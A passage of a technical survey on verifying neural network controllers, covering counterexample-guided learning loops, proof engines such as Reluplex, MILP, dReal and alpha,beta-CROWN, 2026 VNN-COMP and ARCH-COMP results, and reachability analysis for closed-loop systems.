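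The loop can also end when the class is infinite, if the learner always proposes the simplest candidate that fits and only finitely many candidates are at least as simple as a correct one. If c could be any positive whole number, the smallest-first learner would still reach 10.

If c can be any real number, there are infinitely many values below 10 and the argument fails. Suppose the oracle always returns the speed halfway between the highest safe speed and 10 m/s. If c starts at 0, the oracle returns 5, then 7.5, then 8.75 m/s. After ten counterexamples, the rule is safe up to about 9.99 m/s and c is about 9.98. With each round, c gets closer to 10 but never reaches it.

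The loop can even stall far from a solution. Ghosh gives an example in which the controller picks a number u between −1 and 1, the environment picks a number e from the same range, and the specification is u + e ≥ 0. Choosing u = 1 always works. But the learner may start with u = 0, and the oracle may return e = −0.1. The learner then proposes 0.1 and the oracle returns −0.11, then 0.11 and −0.111, and so on. Every candidate fits all the earlier counterexamples and every counterexample is valid, yet u never gets past 1/9. If the oracle returned the worst case, e = −1, the learner would have to propose u = 1 next.

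Ghosh proves a weaker guarantee for oracles that return the worst case. Her controller plans a sequence of actions u, and ρ(u, e) scores the run under disturbances e, where a positive score means the run meets the specification. She assumes that the allowed plans are bounded and that changing u changes the score by at most L times the size of the change. If a plan scores −δ in its worst case, every plan within a distance of δ/L also fails under the same disturbances. Each failure by δ or more therefore rules out a ball of plans, which can happen only finitely many times in a bounded space. So for any δ > 0, the loop either ends or eventually reaches a plan whose score never falls below −δ.

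Falling slightly short still violates the specification. Ghosh addresses this with a variant that explicitly removes the defeated balls and finds a correct plan whenever some plan meets the specification by a fixed margin ε. In practice, this favors choosing a class of controllers that can do slightly better than the specification requires.

The worst-case number of rounds grows like (L/δ)ⁿ, where n is the number of values in the plan. A plan with two actions at each of ten steps has n = 20, so a ratio of 10 gives 10²⁰ rounds. The bound is even less useful for the weights of a network, since even the small cruise-control network of Teuber and colleagues has more than 12,000 of them. Computers store weights with limited precision, so the number of possible networks is finite. But at 32 bits per weight there are at least 2³⁸⁴⁰⁰⁰ of them, so knowing that the loop must end is no help in practice.

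Discarding old counterexamples can also prevent the learner from ever finishing. Engineers are tempted to do it because each counterexample makes the learner's optimisation problem larger. Ghosh describes a car in traffic that risks being blocked by the car ahead if it drives on, and being hit from behind if it stops. Showing that the car cannot safely reach its goal takes at least three counterexamples, so a learner that keeps only the latest one cycles through the same failures forever.

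### Which counterexamples a learner can do without

Jha and Seshia prove theorems about which kinds of counterexample allow a learner to succeed when the concept class is infinite. Examples in their model are natural numbers, which could stand for runs ordered by length, and a concept is a set of these numbers. The learner receives a stream of positive examples that eventually includes every member of the target set, along with counterexamples to its candidates. It succeeds if it settles permanently on the target after finitely many steps, even if it cannot tell that it has.

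They compare arbitrary counterexamples with three special kinds:

| Counterexamples | Compared with arbitrary ones, unlimited memory | Compared with arbitrary ones, finite memory |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest one that exists | equally powerful | equally powerful |
| Only those below a fixed bound | weaker | weaker |
| Only those smaller than a positive example already seen | weaker | neither is more powerful |

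Smallest counterexamples add no power because a learner can find them itself. If the oracle returns 50, the learner can submit {0}, {1}, {2} and so on, and the first candidate the oracle rejects gives the smallest counterexample. This takes only finitely many extra queries. The theorem is about whether the learner succeeds, not how quickly, so it is consistent with the car example, where learning was slowest when the oracle always returned the lowest failing speed.

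A fixed bound corresponds to a verifier that checks only runs up to a certain length. The bound based on positive examples reflects the industrial habit of simulating a system for about as long as its known good runs. An oracle with this second bound misses any crash that takes longer to happen than the good runs lasted.

To see why both bounds make the learner less powerful, suppose the target is either the set of all numbers or the set {0, 1, …, i} for some unknown i. With arbitrary counterexamples, the learner can start by proposing the set of all numbers. If the oracle returns a counterexample, the target is one of the finite sets, and the learner can propose everything up to the largest positive example it has seen. An oracle limited to numbers below a positive example never returns a counterexample, because every number outside {0, 1, …, i} is larger than every number in it. A fixed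 bound has the same effect whenever i is above the bound. The learner then sees only a growing list of positive examples. If it settles on the set of all numbers, it would have wrongly made the same choice for some finite target. If it never does, it fails when the target is the set of all numbers. Jha and Seshia's example leaves out the set of all numbers, but the argument fails without it, because a learner that always proposes everything up to the largest positive example would succeed with no counterexamples.

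Surprisingly, a more limited oracle helps a learner with finite memory solve some problems. Jha and Seshia attribute this to the oracle's replies, which depend on the positive examples that have already appeared. A learner that has forgotten those examples can submit test candidates and work out from the replies how large the examples were. The oracle acts as extra memory, so the result is not a reason to prefer short simulations.

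### How many counterexamples it takes

For a finite class, one measure of difficulty is the teaching dimension, introduced by Goldman and Kearns. For each concept, take the shortest list of labelled examples that no other concept in the class fits. The teaching dimension is the length of the longest of these lists:

TD(𝒞) = max over c in 𝒞 of (min |τ|, over the lists τ that only c fits).

For the braking rules, the single example "safe at 10 m/s" identifies the correct concept E. Identifying S₄, the speeds at which braking at 4 m is safe, takes two examples, such as "safe at 6 m/s" and "unsafe at 7 m/s". No braking rule needs more than two, so the teaching dimension is 2.

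Jha and Seshia give the teaching dimension as a lower bound on the number of examples an OGIS loop needs in the worst case, assuming that only one concept is correct. Goldman and Kearns showed that the teaching dimension can be as large as |𝒞| − 1. For example, suppose a class has one flawless controller and n others that each fail in exactly one state, with no two failing in the same state. The examples must cover all n of those states to distinguish the flawless controller from the others.

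If the learner happens to propose the correct controller first, a correctness query returns "yes", which proves the controller correct, and the loop ends without any counterexamples. The lower bound therefore applies only when the examples alone have to eliminate every other candidate, as in synthesis from distinguishing inputs. Jha and Seshia also state it for correctness queries, but their count leaves out the information in the final "yes".

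Finding the smallest set of counterexamples that rules out every wrong candidate is also hard. Each counterexample rules out some of the wrong candidates, so this is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Jha and Seshia use set cover to show that solving a finite synthesis problem with the minimum number of queries is NP-hard for any interface that consists of correctness queries, with or without witness queries. The proof also extends to distinguishing inputs. It does not show that every synthesis problem is slow to solve, because a loop can use more counterexamples than the minimum.

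### What this means for training a network

The theory's main assumption about the learner is that it is consistent, meaning that it returns a candidate that fits every stored counterexample whenever one exists. Gradient descent does not meet this assumption, because it lowers an average penalty and may stop at weights that still fail some counterexamples. The oracle can then return the same counterexample again, so the argument that every round makes progress no longer holds. The theorems also give no useful estimate of how many rounds to expect. According to Jha and Seshia, the teaching dimension is unknown even for simple programs that use only linear arithmetic on integers.

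If a sound verifier proves the final network correct, the guarantee holds regardless of whether training was consistent, how the counterexamples were chosen, or whether the loop was certain to end. These factors affect only the chance of reaching a proof and the time it takes.

Some practical advice carries over, but without a proof that it works. It makes sense to have the oracle look for severe violations instead of marginal ones, to keep old counterexamples in the training data, and to train for a margin beyond what the specification requires. Networks also need some structure that extends a correction at one state to similar states, because a large network can otherwise learn to brake at one counterexample and still coast at a state very close to it.

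Training can succeed even when theory does not guarantee it, as it did for the cruise controller of Teuber and colleagues. Methods that learn certificates along with controllers use the same loop of learning from counterexamples.

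## Choosing a proof engine for the network

A learning loop gives a guarantee only if the verifier that accepts the final candidate is sound, so the engineer needs a verifier that can handle both the network and the plant equations. The verifier usually has to check whether F(x) ≤ c for every x in a box, where F is a function built from the network and the specification, and the box sets a lower and an upper limit on each input.

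Several kinds of engine can answer this, and a small example shows how they differ:

F(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ 1.5 for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

ReLU(z) means max(0, z), a common nonlinear function in neural networks. F is therefore a network with one input and two neurons. It equals |x|, so its maximum is 1 and the property is true.

Interval arithmetic passes ranges forward through the network. Each neuron outputs between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2, which is above 1.5 and makes the result inconclusive. The ranges allow both neurons to output 1 at once, although one outputs 1 only at x = 1 and the other only at x = −1. Splitting the box at 0 solves the problem. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1, and the same bound holds for the other half by symmetry.

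### SMT solvers that split on ReLU units

A ReLU with input z and output y is either active (z ≥ 0 and y = z) or inactive (z ≤ 0 and y = 0). Once the case for every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can decide whether a violation exists. Trying every combination of cases takes four runs for two ReLUs, but about 10⁹⁰ for 300.

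Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, puts off these splits for as long as it can. It starts by ignoring the link between each unit's input and output. In the example, simplex might then propose x = 0, y₁ = 1.6 and y₂ = 0, which exceeds 1.5 but breaks the rule y₁ = ReLU(x). Reluplex changes one of the values and tries again. If the same unit keeps breaking its rule, Reluplex splits on that unit. In the case x ≥ 0, y₁ equals x and is at most 1. The second unit's input, −x, cannot be positive, so y₂ = 0 and no violation exists. The same reasoning rules out a violation when x ≤ 0, so the answer is "unsat". Reluplex needed only one split because fixing the first unit's case also fixed the second's.

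Marabou, the verifier that Vehicle uses, is the successor to Reluplex. A newer tool, NeuralSAT, adds a technique from solvers for true/false logic. When a set of cases leads to a contradiction, the tool records the choices responsible and avoids repeating them.

### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) maximises a linear quantity when some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable s that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. If the unit's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, these constraints describe it exactly:

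y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

The solver first lets s take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear and gives an upper bound on the true maximum. Then y₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and y₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, which proves the property without trying any cases. When the bound is too loose, the solver fixes some s to 0 or 1 and repeats.

The bound depends heavily on the limits l and u. If the only known limits on the neurons' inputs were −10 and 10, the same constraints would give a bound of 10, and the solver would have to branch.

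If a MILP solver runs to completion on a false property, it returns the worst violation. Counterexamples of this kind kept the learning loop short in the braking example. If the solver stops early, it still gives a valid upper bound on the worst violation, which may be enough to prove a property.

### dReal and delta-satisfiability

Reluplex and MILP need constraints made of straight pieces. A pendulum's equations contain a sine, and some networks use smooth functions such as tanh. No algorithm can decide every formula with sines over unbounded real numbers. dReal, an SMT solver that Sicun Gao and colleagues published in 2013, avoids this obstacle by allowing a small tolerance δ. It has two possible answers:

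- **unsat**: the formula has no solution, which proves the property.
- **delta-sat**: the formula has a solution once every inequality is loosened by δ.

dReal works on boxes. It discards regions where interval arithmetic rules out a solution and splits the rest until they are small enough to give one of these answers.

An exact solver can prove the 10 m braking rule safe, because v²/10 > 10 has no solution in the allowed range. But with δ = 0.01, the loosened condition is v²/10 > 9.99, which v = 10 satisfies, so dReal may return delta-sat even though the controller is safe. A smaller δ doesn't help, because v = 10 satisfies the loosened condition for every positive δ. If the car brakes at 10.1 m instead, the loosened condition is v²/10 > 10.09, which has no solution, so dReal must return unsat.

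The faulty 9.9 m rule also produces delta-sat, but the engineer can tell the two results apart by testing the original condition at the reported point. At v = 10 the car needs 10 m, which exceeds 9.9 m but not 10 m, so the point is a real counterexample only for the 9.9 m rule.

### Sum-of-squares programming

Sum-of-squares (SOS) programming tries to prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. It searches for these squares with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. It can handle a ReLU because y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to the polynomial conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

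In the example, y₁(y₁ − x) = 0 and y₂(y₂ + x) = 0. Under these conditions,

1.5 − y₁ − y₂ = ½ + ½(1 − y₁ − y₂)² + ½(x − y₁ + y₂)² + ½(1 − x²).

The squares can't be negative, and neither can 1 − x² for x between −1 and 1. The right-hand side is therefore positive, which proves the property. Anyone can check the proof by expanding the brackets and substituting xy₁ for y₁² and −xy₂ for y₂².

If the search fails, the property may still be true, because a proof might need polynomials of higher degree. The search problem also grows quickly. With 300 variables and squares of quadratic polynomials, a direct encoding needs a matrix with about 45,000 rows. SOS is therefore best suited to small networks and polynomial plants with few variables.

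### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation replaces each nonlinear function with a straight line above it and another below it. Li and colleagues, who develop the verifier α,β-CROWN, give these bounds for a ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper lines for the two neurons are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. When they are added, the x terms cancel and the sum is 1, which proves the property without any split. Interval arithmetic misses this cancellation because it discards the neurons' shared dependence on x.

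In a deeper network, the method works backwards from the output. It replaces the last layer's ReLUs with lines, rewrites the result in terms of the layer before, and continues until only the inputs remain. When bounding from above, it uses the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative. The final expression is linear, so its maximum over the box is at a corner. The pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training. The same procedure can compute the limits l and u for each neuron when run on the part of the network that leads to it.

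### Branch and bound

Straight lines are not always close enough. Suppose we want to prove that

h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) ≤ 0.6 for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to ½ at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so the property is true. Linear bounds give

h(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(2x − 1).

The best choice, α = ¼, gives a bound of 0.75, which is too high. Branch and bound splits the box in two and bounds h on each half separately. On the half from −1 to 0, both neurons are inactive and h is 0. On the half from 0 to 1, the first neuron is always active, so its output is exactly x. With α = ½ the bound becomes x − ½(2x − 1) = ½, which completes the proof.

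Splitting also helps with smooth functions. On the range from 0 to 10, the line 10v lies above v² by as much as 25. If we split the range in half, the line for each half lies above v² by at most 6.25, so halving the range quarters the error. α,β-CROWN has linear bounds for multiplication, division, sine, exponentials and many other operations. It can therefore handle conditions such as d ≥ v²/10, which the 2024 version of Vehicle had to reject.

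According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN normally starts by searching for a counterexample, following the gradient from many starting points. If that fails, it computes bounds once for the whole box. It then splits any box it cannot settle and keeps looking for counterexamples in the smaller boxes. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

The choice of which input to split affects how long the proof takes. The simplest rule splits the widest side of the box. Another multiplies each width by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound and splits the input with the largest product. If one input has width 10 and coefficient 0.1, and another has width 1 and coefficient 5, the products are 1 and 5, so the second rule splits the narrower input, which has more influence on the bound. Li and colleagues often prefer this rule but note that it does not always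 help.

Some specifications make the verifier split input boxes endlessly. For example, "if the gap is at most v²/10, brake" is equivalent to "the gap is more than v²/10, or the network brakes", and a box passes once one of these two conditions holds throughout it. If the network starts to brake exactly at v²/10, boxes that cross the boundary can fail both conditions however small they are. The splitting ends if the network starts to brake half a metre earlier, because all small enough boxes then pass.

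### Why no engine is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violation is NP-complete when the conditions on its inputs and outputs are linear. Checking a proposed violation is easy because it only requires running the network. Finding one is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. No known method solves 3-SAT quickly in every case.

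A network can encode such a list, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or not c", the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network has one such neuron per clause, and its first output is 1 minus their sum, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The inputs must also be exactly 0 or 1. To check this, the second output sums the function h from the last example over all the inputs, since h is 0 at those two values and positive in between. The clauses have a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0.

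The verification competition VNN-COMP includes a benchmark of this kind, with 50 solvable lists and 50 unsolvable ones, using up to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that four of the 13 tools in the 2026 round settled all 100 cases. Another tool, NNV, solved all 50 solvable lists but could not prove any of the others unsolvable. NP-completeness concerns how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with size, so it does not rule out success on problems of this size.

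### What makes a proof expensive

**Unstable units.** A ReLU whose input cannot change sign within the box is linear there and needs no split. Unstable units, whose inputs can take either sign, require the most computation. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's ReluSplitter tool makes proofs harder by rewriting a network to compute the same function with more unstable units. How hard a proof is therefore depends on how the network represents its function as well as on the function itself. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 120 cases in a benchmark of original and rewritten networks, whereas NNV settled 57. Training can reduce the number of unstable units.

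**Input dimension.** Halving a box of inputs along every dimension produces 32 smaller boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, which would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Input splitting is therefore more practical for controllers that read a few measured quantities than for those that read camera images. For networks with many inputs, α,β-CROWN can instead split on whether individual neurons are active.

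The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 on two transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Transformers multiply and divide intermediate results, and these operations are harder to bound than ReLUs. The comparison is rough because α,β-CROWN had 20 minutes per case on the classifier and 100 seconds on the transformers, and the transformer benchmark left out the easiest cases.

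**Parallel hardware.** Boxes can be bounded independently, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound tens of thousands at once. Li and colleagues argue that SMT, MILP and SOS methods scale poorly because they make little use of this parallelism. The competition results partly support this, though they are not a controlled test. The eight highest-ranked tools in 2026 all ran on machines with GPUs, and the three that chose machines without them came 9th, 11th and 12th. However, NNV, which came fifth, ran all but one of its methods on the ordinary processor.

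### The 2017 ACAS Xu study

The first large test of Reluplex was on the 45 prototype networks of ACAS Xu. Each network has five inputs that describe the encounter, 300 ReLU units in six layers, and five outputs, one for each possible command. The system issues the command with the lowest output.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including the one about an intruder straight ahead. Individual checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The study showed that a solver could prove useful properties of a network with far too many combinations of active and inactive units to check one by one.

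VNN-COMP still uses these networks, checking four of the properties on all 45 and the other six on one network each, for 186 cases in total. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each settled every case within the 116-second limit, proving 139 and refuting 47. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 cases. Part of the gain comes from faster hardware.

These are all open-loop properties, each about a single network, so proving them does not show that an aircraft avoids a collision. The 47 refuted cases are inputs that produce an unexpected output, which does not necessarily lead to a crash.

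### VNN-COMP in 2026

The 2026 competition's regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 cases, and its extended track had six more with 245 cases. The table shows the seven highest-ranked tools in the regular track, along with their 2025 results from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. "Settled" means the tool gave a correct proof or counterexample.

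| Tool | Settled, 2026 | Share of cases, 2026 | Wrong answers, 2026 | Settled, 2025 | Wrong answers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1 | 2,575 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 0 | did not enter | |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 0 | 2,092 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 94 | 2,437 | 5 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 59% | 0 | 1,101 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 53% | 1 | 1,872 | 2 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 61% | 0 | did not enter | |

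The 2025 regular track had 16 benchmarks, so the raw counts do not measure progress. Comparing each tool with the year's winner, α,β-CROWN in both years, is more informative. NeuralSAT settled 95% as many cases as α,β-CROWN in 2025 and 83% as many in 2026, while NNV rose from 43% to 63%.

Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It combines several of the methods above, including linear bounds, MILP and branch and bound on a GPU.

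Counterexamples account for many of the settled cases and are often easy to find. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the advantage of an advanced verifier over a basic one is mostly in finding proofs.

The ranking also does not fully reflect some tools' errors, because the 150-point penalty for a wrong answer cannot take a tool's score on a benchmark below zero. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on one benchmark, so those errors lost it at most that benchmark's points, and it still came fourth overall. An error can be a false proof or an invalid counterexample. Agate made the most errors, 955, and its developer attributes many of them to a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples.

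Some false proofs may go unnoticed. The verifier ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties in a transformer benchmark, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full credit because no other tool found a valid counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had removed cases with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its reported proofs are weak evidence that the 200 properties hold.

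α,β-CROWN's lead also needs some caution. Its team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, and entrants can tune their tools to each one. Vibecheck came within 3% of its total score, however, so the results support the general approach more strongly than they support one tool.

Three benchmarks bear directly on control:

| Benchmark | Cases | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NNV |
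|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Stability certificates for a simulated quadrotor | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 9 |
| Nonlinear adaptive cruise control | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 | 19 |

The tools differ more on the quadrotor benchmark than in the overall ranking. PyRAT and NNV found counterexamples but proved no cases, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68.

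On the cruise-control benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 cases and refuted the other 16, while NNV proved 18 and refuted one. Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17, so each must have refuted at least one case that α,β-CROWN proved. No tool lost points for this, probably because of a new rule about rounding. Under that rule, a counterexample that misses the violation by no more than 0.0001 when rerun earns full points but does not count as evidence against another tool's proof. For a case this close to the limit, an engineer should treat the answer as unsettled or require a larger margin.

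### Matching the engine to the problem

The choice depends first on which functions appear in the formula, and then on what the engineer needs from a failed proof. If the engineer needs the worst violation, MILP provides it for ReLU networks, and α,β-CROWN has an optimisation mode that searches for it in more general problems. That mode discards any box whose bound rules out a worse violation than the worst found so far. If time runs out, the gap between that violation and the bounds on the remaining boxes shows how much worse the true worst case could be.

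The guarantee behind an "unsat" result also varies by tool and is worth checking. SobolBox, a competition entrant, relies on sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes its unsat results as unsound. NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The table below assumes a sound method, exact arithmetic and a verifier without bugs.

| Problem | Engine | Proof | Counterexample | Inconclusive |
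|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network with linear conditions | SMT with case splits (Reluplex, Marabou) | "unsat": no violation exists | "sat": the solver returns a violating input | Timeout |
| Small ReLU network where the worst violation matters | MILP | The upper bound on the maximum is within the limit | A feasible input exceeds the limit; at the optimum it is the worst one | Timeout with the upper bound still above the limit |
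| Few variables, with functions such as sine or tanh | dReal | "unsat": no violation exists | None directly; a "delta-sat" point counts only if it violates the original formula | "delta-sat" without such a point, or timeout |
| Polynomial plant with few variables and a small network | SOS programming | The solver finds a sum-of-squares expression | None | No expression found at the chosen degree |
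| Larger network, or a network combined with nonlinear plant equations | Linear bounds with branch and bound (α,β-CROWN) | "verified": the bounds meet the condition on every box | "falsified": the tool returns a violating input | "unknown": time ran out with some boxes unsettled |

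## Proving safety over time by computing reachable states

A network verifier bounds a formula over one box of inputs. In a closed loop, each resulting state becomes the next input, and errors in the bounds carry over. Reachability analysis follows all possible runs at once. It computes a set that contains every state the plant could be in after one control period, starts the next period from that set, and repeats this until the time limit.

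### One control period

Suppose the car can now brake at any rate up to 5 m/s², and a network updates the rate every 0.1 seconds and holds it constant in between. One period of the analysis goes as follows:

1. **Enclose the current states.** Here they lie in the box with a gap d from 20 to 21 m and a closing speed v from 9 to 10 m/s.
2. **Bound the network's output over that box.** Suppose a network verifier shows that the car brakes at between 2 and 3 m/s².
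3. **Propagate the box through the plant equations.** The speed falls by 0.2 to 0.3 m/s, so it ends between 8.7 and 9.8 m/s. The gap ends between 19.01 and 20.12 m.
4. **Cover the time between updates.** During the period, the gap is always between 19.01 and 21 m.
5. **Compare with the unsafe set.** The gap stays above zero, so the period is safe, and the box from step 3 becomes the starting box for the next one.

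Step 4 is easy for the car because its motion has a simple formula. Most nonlinear plants have no such formula, so a tool tries a larger box, bounds the rates of change inside it, and checks that no run can leave it before the period ends.

If the computed sets never touch the unsafe set, the controller is safe up to the time limit. If they do, the result is inconclusive, because the sets are over-approximations. To prove that the controller reaches a goal, Akinwande and colleagues require the whole computed set to lie inside the goal at a single step. This is stricter than their specification, which lets different runs reach the goal at different times.

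### Why the sets grow

In the example, the width of the computed range of speeds grew from 1 to 1.1 m/s because the calculation combined the highest speed with the weakest braking. Suppose the network actually brakes at v − 7, which is 3 m/s² at 10 m/s and 2 m/s² at 9 m/s. Faster cars then brake harder, so the true range narrows to 0.9 m/s. After five periods, the computed range is 1.6 m/s wide and the true one is 0.6 m/s wide.

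The shape of the set causes another error, the wrapping effect. Suppose the plant rotates a square of states by 45 degrees at each step, and the tool encloses the result in an upright box. The box has to be as wide as the square's diagonal, which makes it √2 times as wide as the square. The next step rotates the whole box, including the corners that no real state occupies. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the original square and has 1,024 times its area, although the true set has not grown.

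This can hide a system's stability. If the plant also shrinks the square to 80% of its width at each step, the true set soon becomes tiny, but the box still grows by 13% per step.

Larger sets also make the bounds on the network and plant looser at the next step, so the growth can speed up.

### Better ways to describe a set

**Zonotopes.** A zonotope is the set of points

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₘgₘ, with every β between −1 and 1,

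where c is the centre and the g's are fixed vectors. A square needs two vectors. To rotate it, the tool rotates the centre and the vectors, which is exact, so ten rotations add no error. Disturbances and approximation errors add new vectors at each step, however, and the tool eventually has to merge some of them, which brings back a little wrapping. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of the β's, so they can describe curved sets. Star sets instead allow extra linear constraints on the β's. This suits ReLU networks, because cutting a star set where a unit switches on leaves two star sets.

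A **Taylor model** is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the error. For example, sin x lies within 0.0003 of x − x³/6 for angles up to 0.5 radians. The polynomial can be written in terms of the starting state, so the tool tracks how later states depend on it. With the braking rule v − 7, the speed after five periods is 0.59v₀ + 2.87, where v₀ is the starting speed. This formula gives the true width of the speed range, 0.6 m/s. For a real network, the error interval must also cover the difference between the network and the polynomial, and it can still grow over time.

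A tool can also split the starting set and analyze each piece separately. In the rotating example, the box around each piece still becomes 32 times wider in ten steps, so keeping every final box no wider than the original square takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 pieces for ten steps and about a million for twenty. Splitting works best with a representation that already limits this growth.

### The main tools

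According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early tools that passed a network's bounds to a separate plant analyzer often had large over-approximation errors. Sherlock reduced these errors by approximating the network with a polynomial that could be combined with the plant model. Later versions of Verisig adopted Taylor models and added techniques to control the error interval.

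| Tool | Plants | Sets | Most recent ARCH-COMP entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisig 2.0 (2021) | Nonlinear and hybrid | Taylor models | Not in 2025 or 2026 |
| POLAR (2022) | Nonlinear | Taylor models | Not in 2025 or 2026 |
| NNV | Linear; nonlinear with help from CORA | Star sets | 2025 |
| CORA | Linear and nonlinear | Polynomial zonotopes | 2026 |
| JuliaReach | Nonlinear | Taylor models for the plant, zonotopes for the network | 2026 |
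| CROWN-Reach | Nonlinear | Taylor models for the plant, linear bounds for the network | 2026 |
| immrax | Nonlinear, with a controller that reacts continuously | Boxes and polytopes | 2026 |

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of tools for verifying continuous and hybrid systems, with a category for neural network controllers. Run times can differ widely between tools even on the single pendulum, a task with only two state variables. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which NNV split the starting set into 1,400 pieces and took 99 seconds, while JuliaReach used 12 pieces and took 11 seconds. JuliaReach's time fell to 4 seconds in 2026.

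### ARCH-COMP in 2026

The 2026 round had four tools and 12 benchmarks, some with several controllers or settings. The results below are a selection from *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). All tools ran on the same hardware, but developers tuned their tools' settings for individual tasks, and the organisers do not rank the tools.

| Task | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
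|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Unicycle reaching a target | 4 | Proved, 8 s | Proved, 11 s | Proved, 7 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | Unknown | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Airplane | 12 | Refuted, 7 s | Refuted, 6 s | Refuted, 2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
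| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | Unknown | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

The two navigation controllers do the same job, but the robust one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one. CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for the robust controller and 640 for the standard one. The training method can therefore affect how much computation a proof takes more than the choice of tool does.

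Several tools handled only a smaller set of starting states than the task specified. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor safe only after narrowing the starting range from ±0.4 to ±0.004 in each of six variables. On the cart-pole, where the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, CORA reduced each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. In the docking task, the spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the task's difficulty to this nonlinear limit. The starting set also leaves a very small margin, since the fastest starting speed is 0.396 and the limit at the nearest starting position is 0.403. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the starting velocities.

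A "refuted" answer can be as rigorous as a proof. CORA first looks for a violation by random simulation. Ordinary simulation has rounding and integration errors, so CORA then confirms the violation by computing a reachable set around the failing run.

Some verdicts depend on how the tool models the controller. immrax assumes that the network updates its command continuously, whereas the benchmarks hold each command until the next update. The other three tools prove that the single pendulum is safe, but immrax refutes this by finding a run that fails to reach the safe range in time. immrax's result on the attitude-control task is unclear, because the report's table lists a refutation while its text describes a proof.

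The aircraft-avoidance benchmark requires safety for every acceleration the pilot might choose. The tools assumed that the pilot always picks the middle option, or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. Proofs under either assumption do not cover a pilot who switches between options, because a different acceleration can also change the advice the networks give next.

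The set of solved tasks has barely changed since 2025. The main improvement was in speed, with JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14. The controllers are small, with at most about a thousand neurons. Network verifiers can handle far larger networks when they check a single evaluation, so much of the difficulty comes from the controller's repeated interaction with the plant.

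### Branch and bound over a whole run

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues presented CLIPPER, which applies the linear bounds and splitting used by network verifiers to the whole closed loop. It combines all the time steps into one graph containing both the network and the plant. It encloses each nonlinear plant term between flat surfaces and passes linear bounds through the graph, so a bound on a late state can still depend on the starting state.

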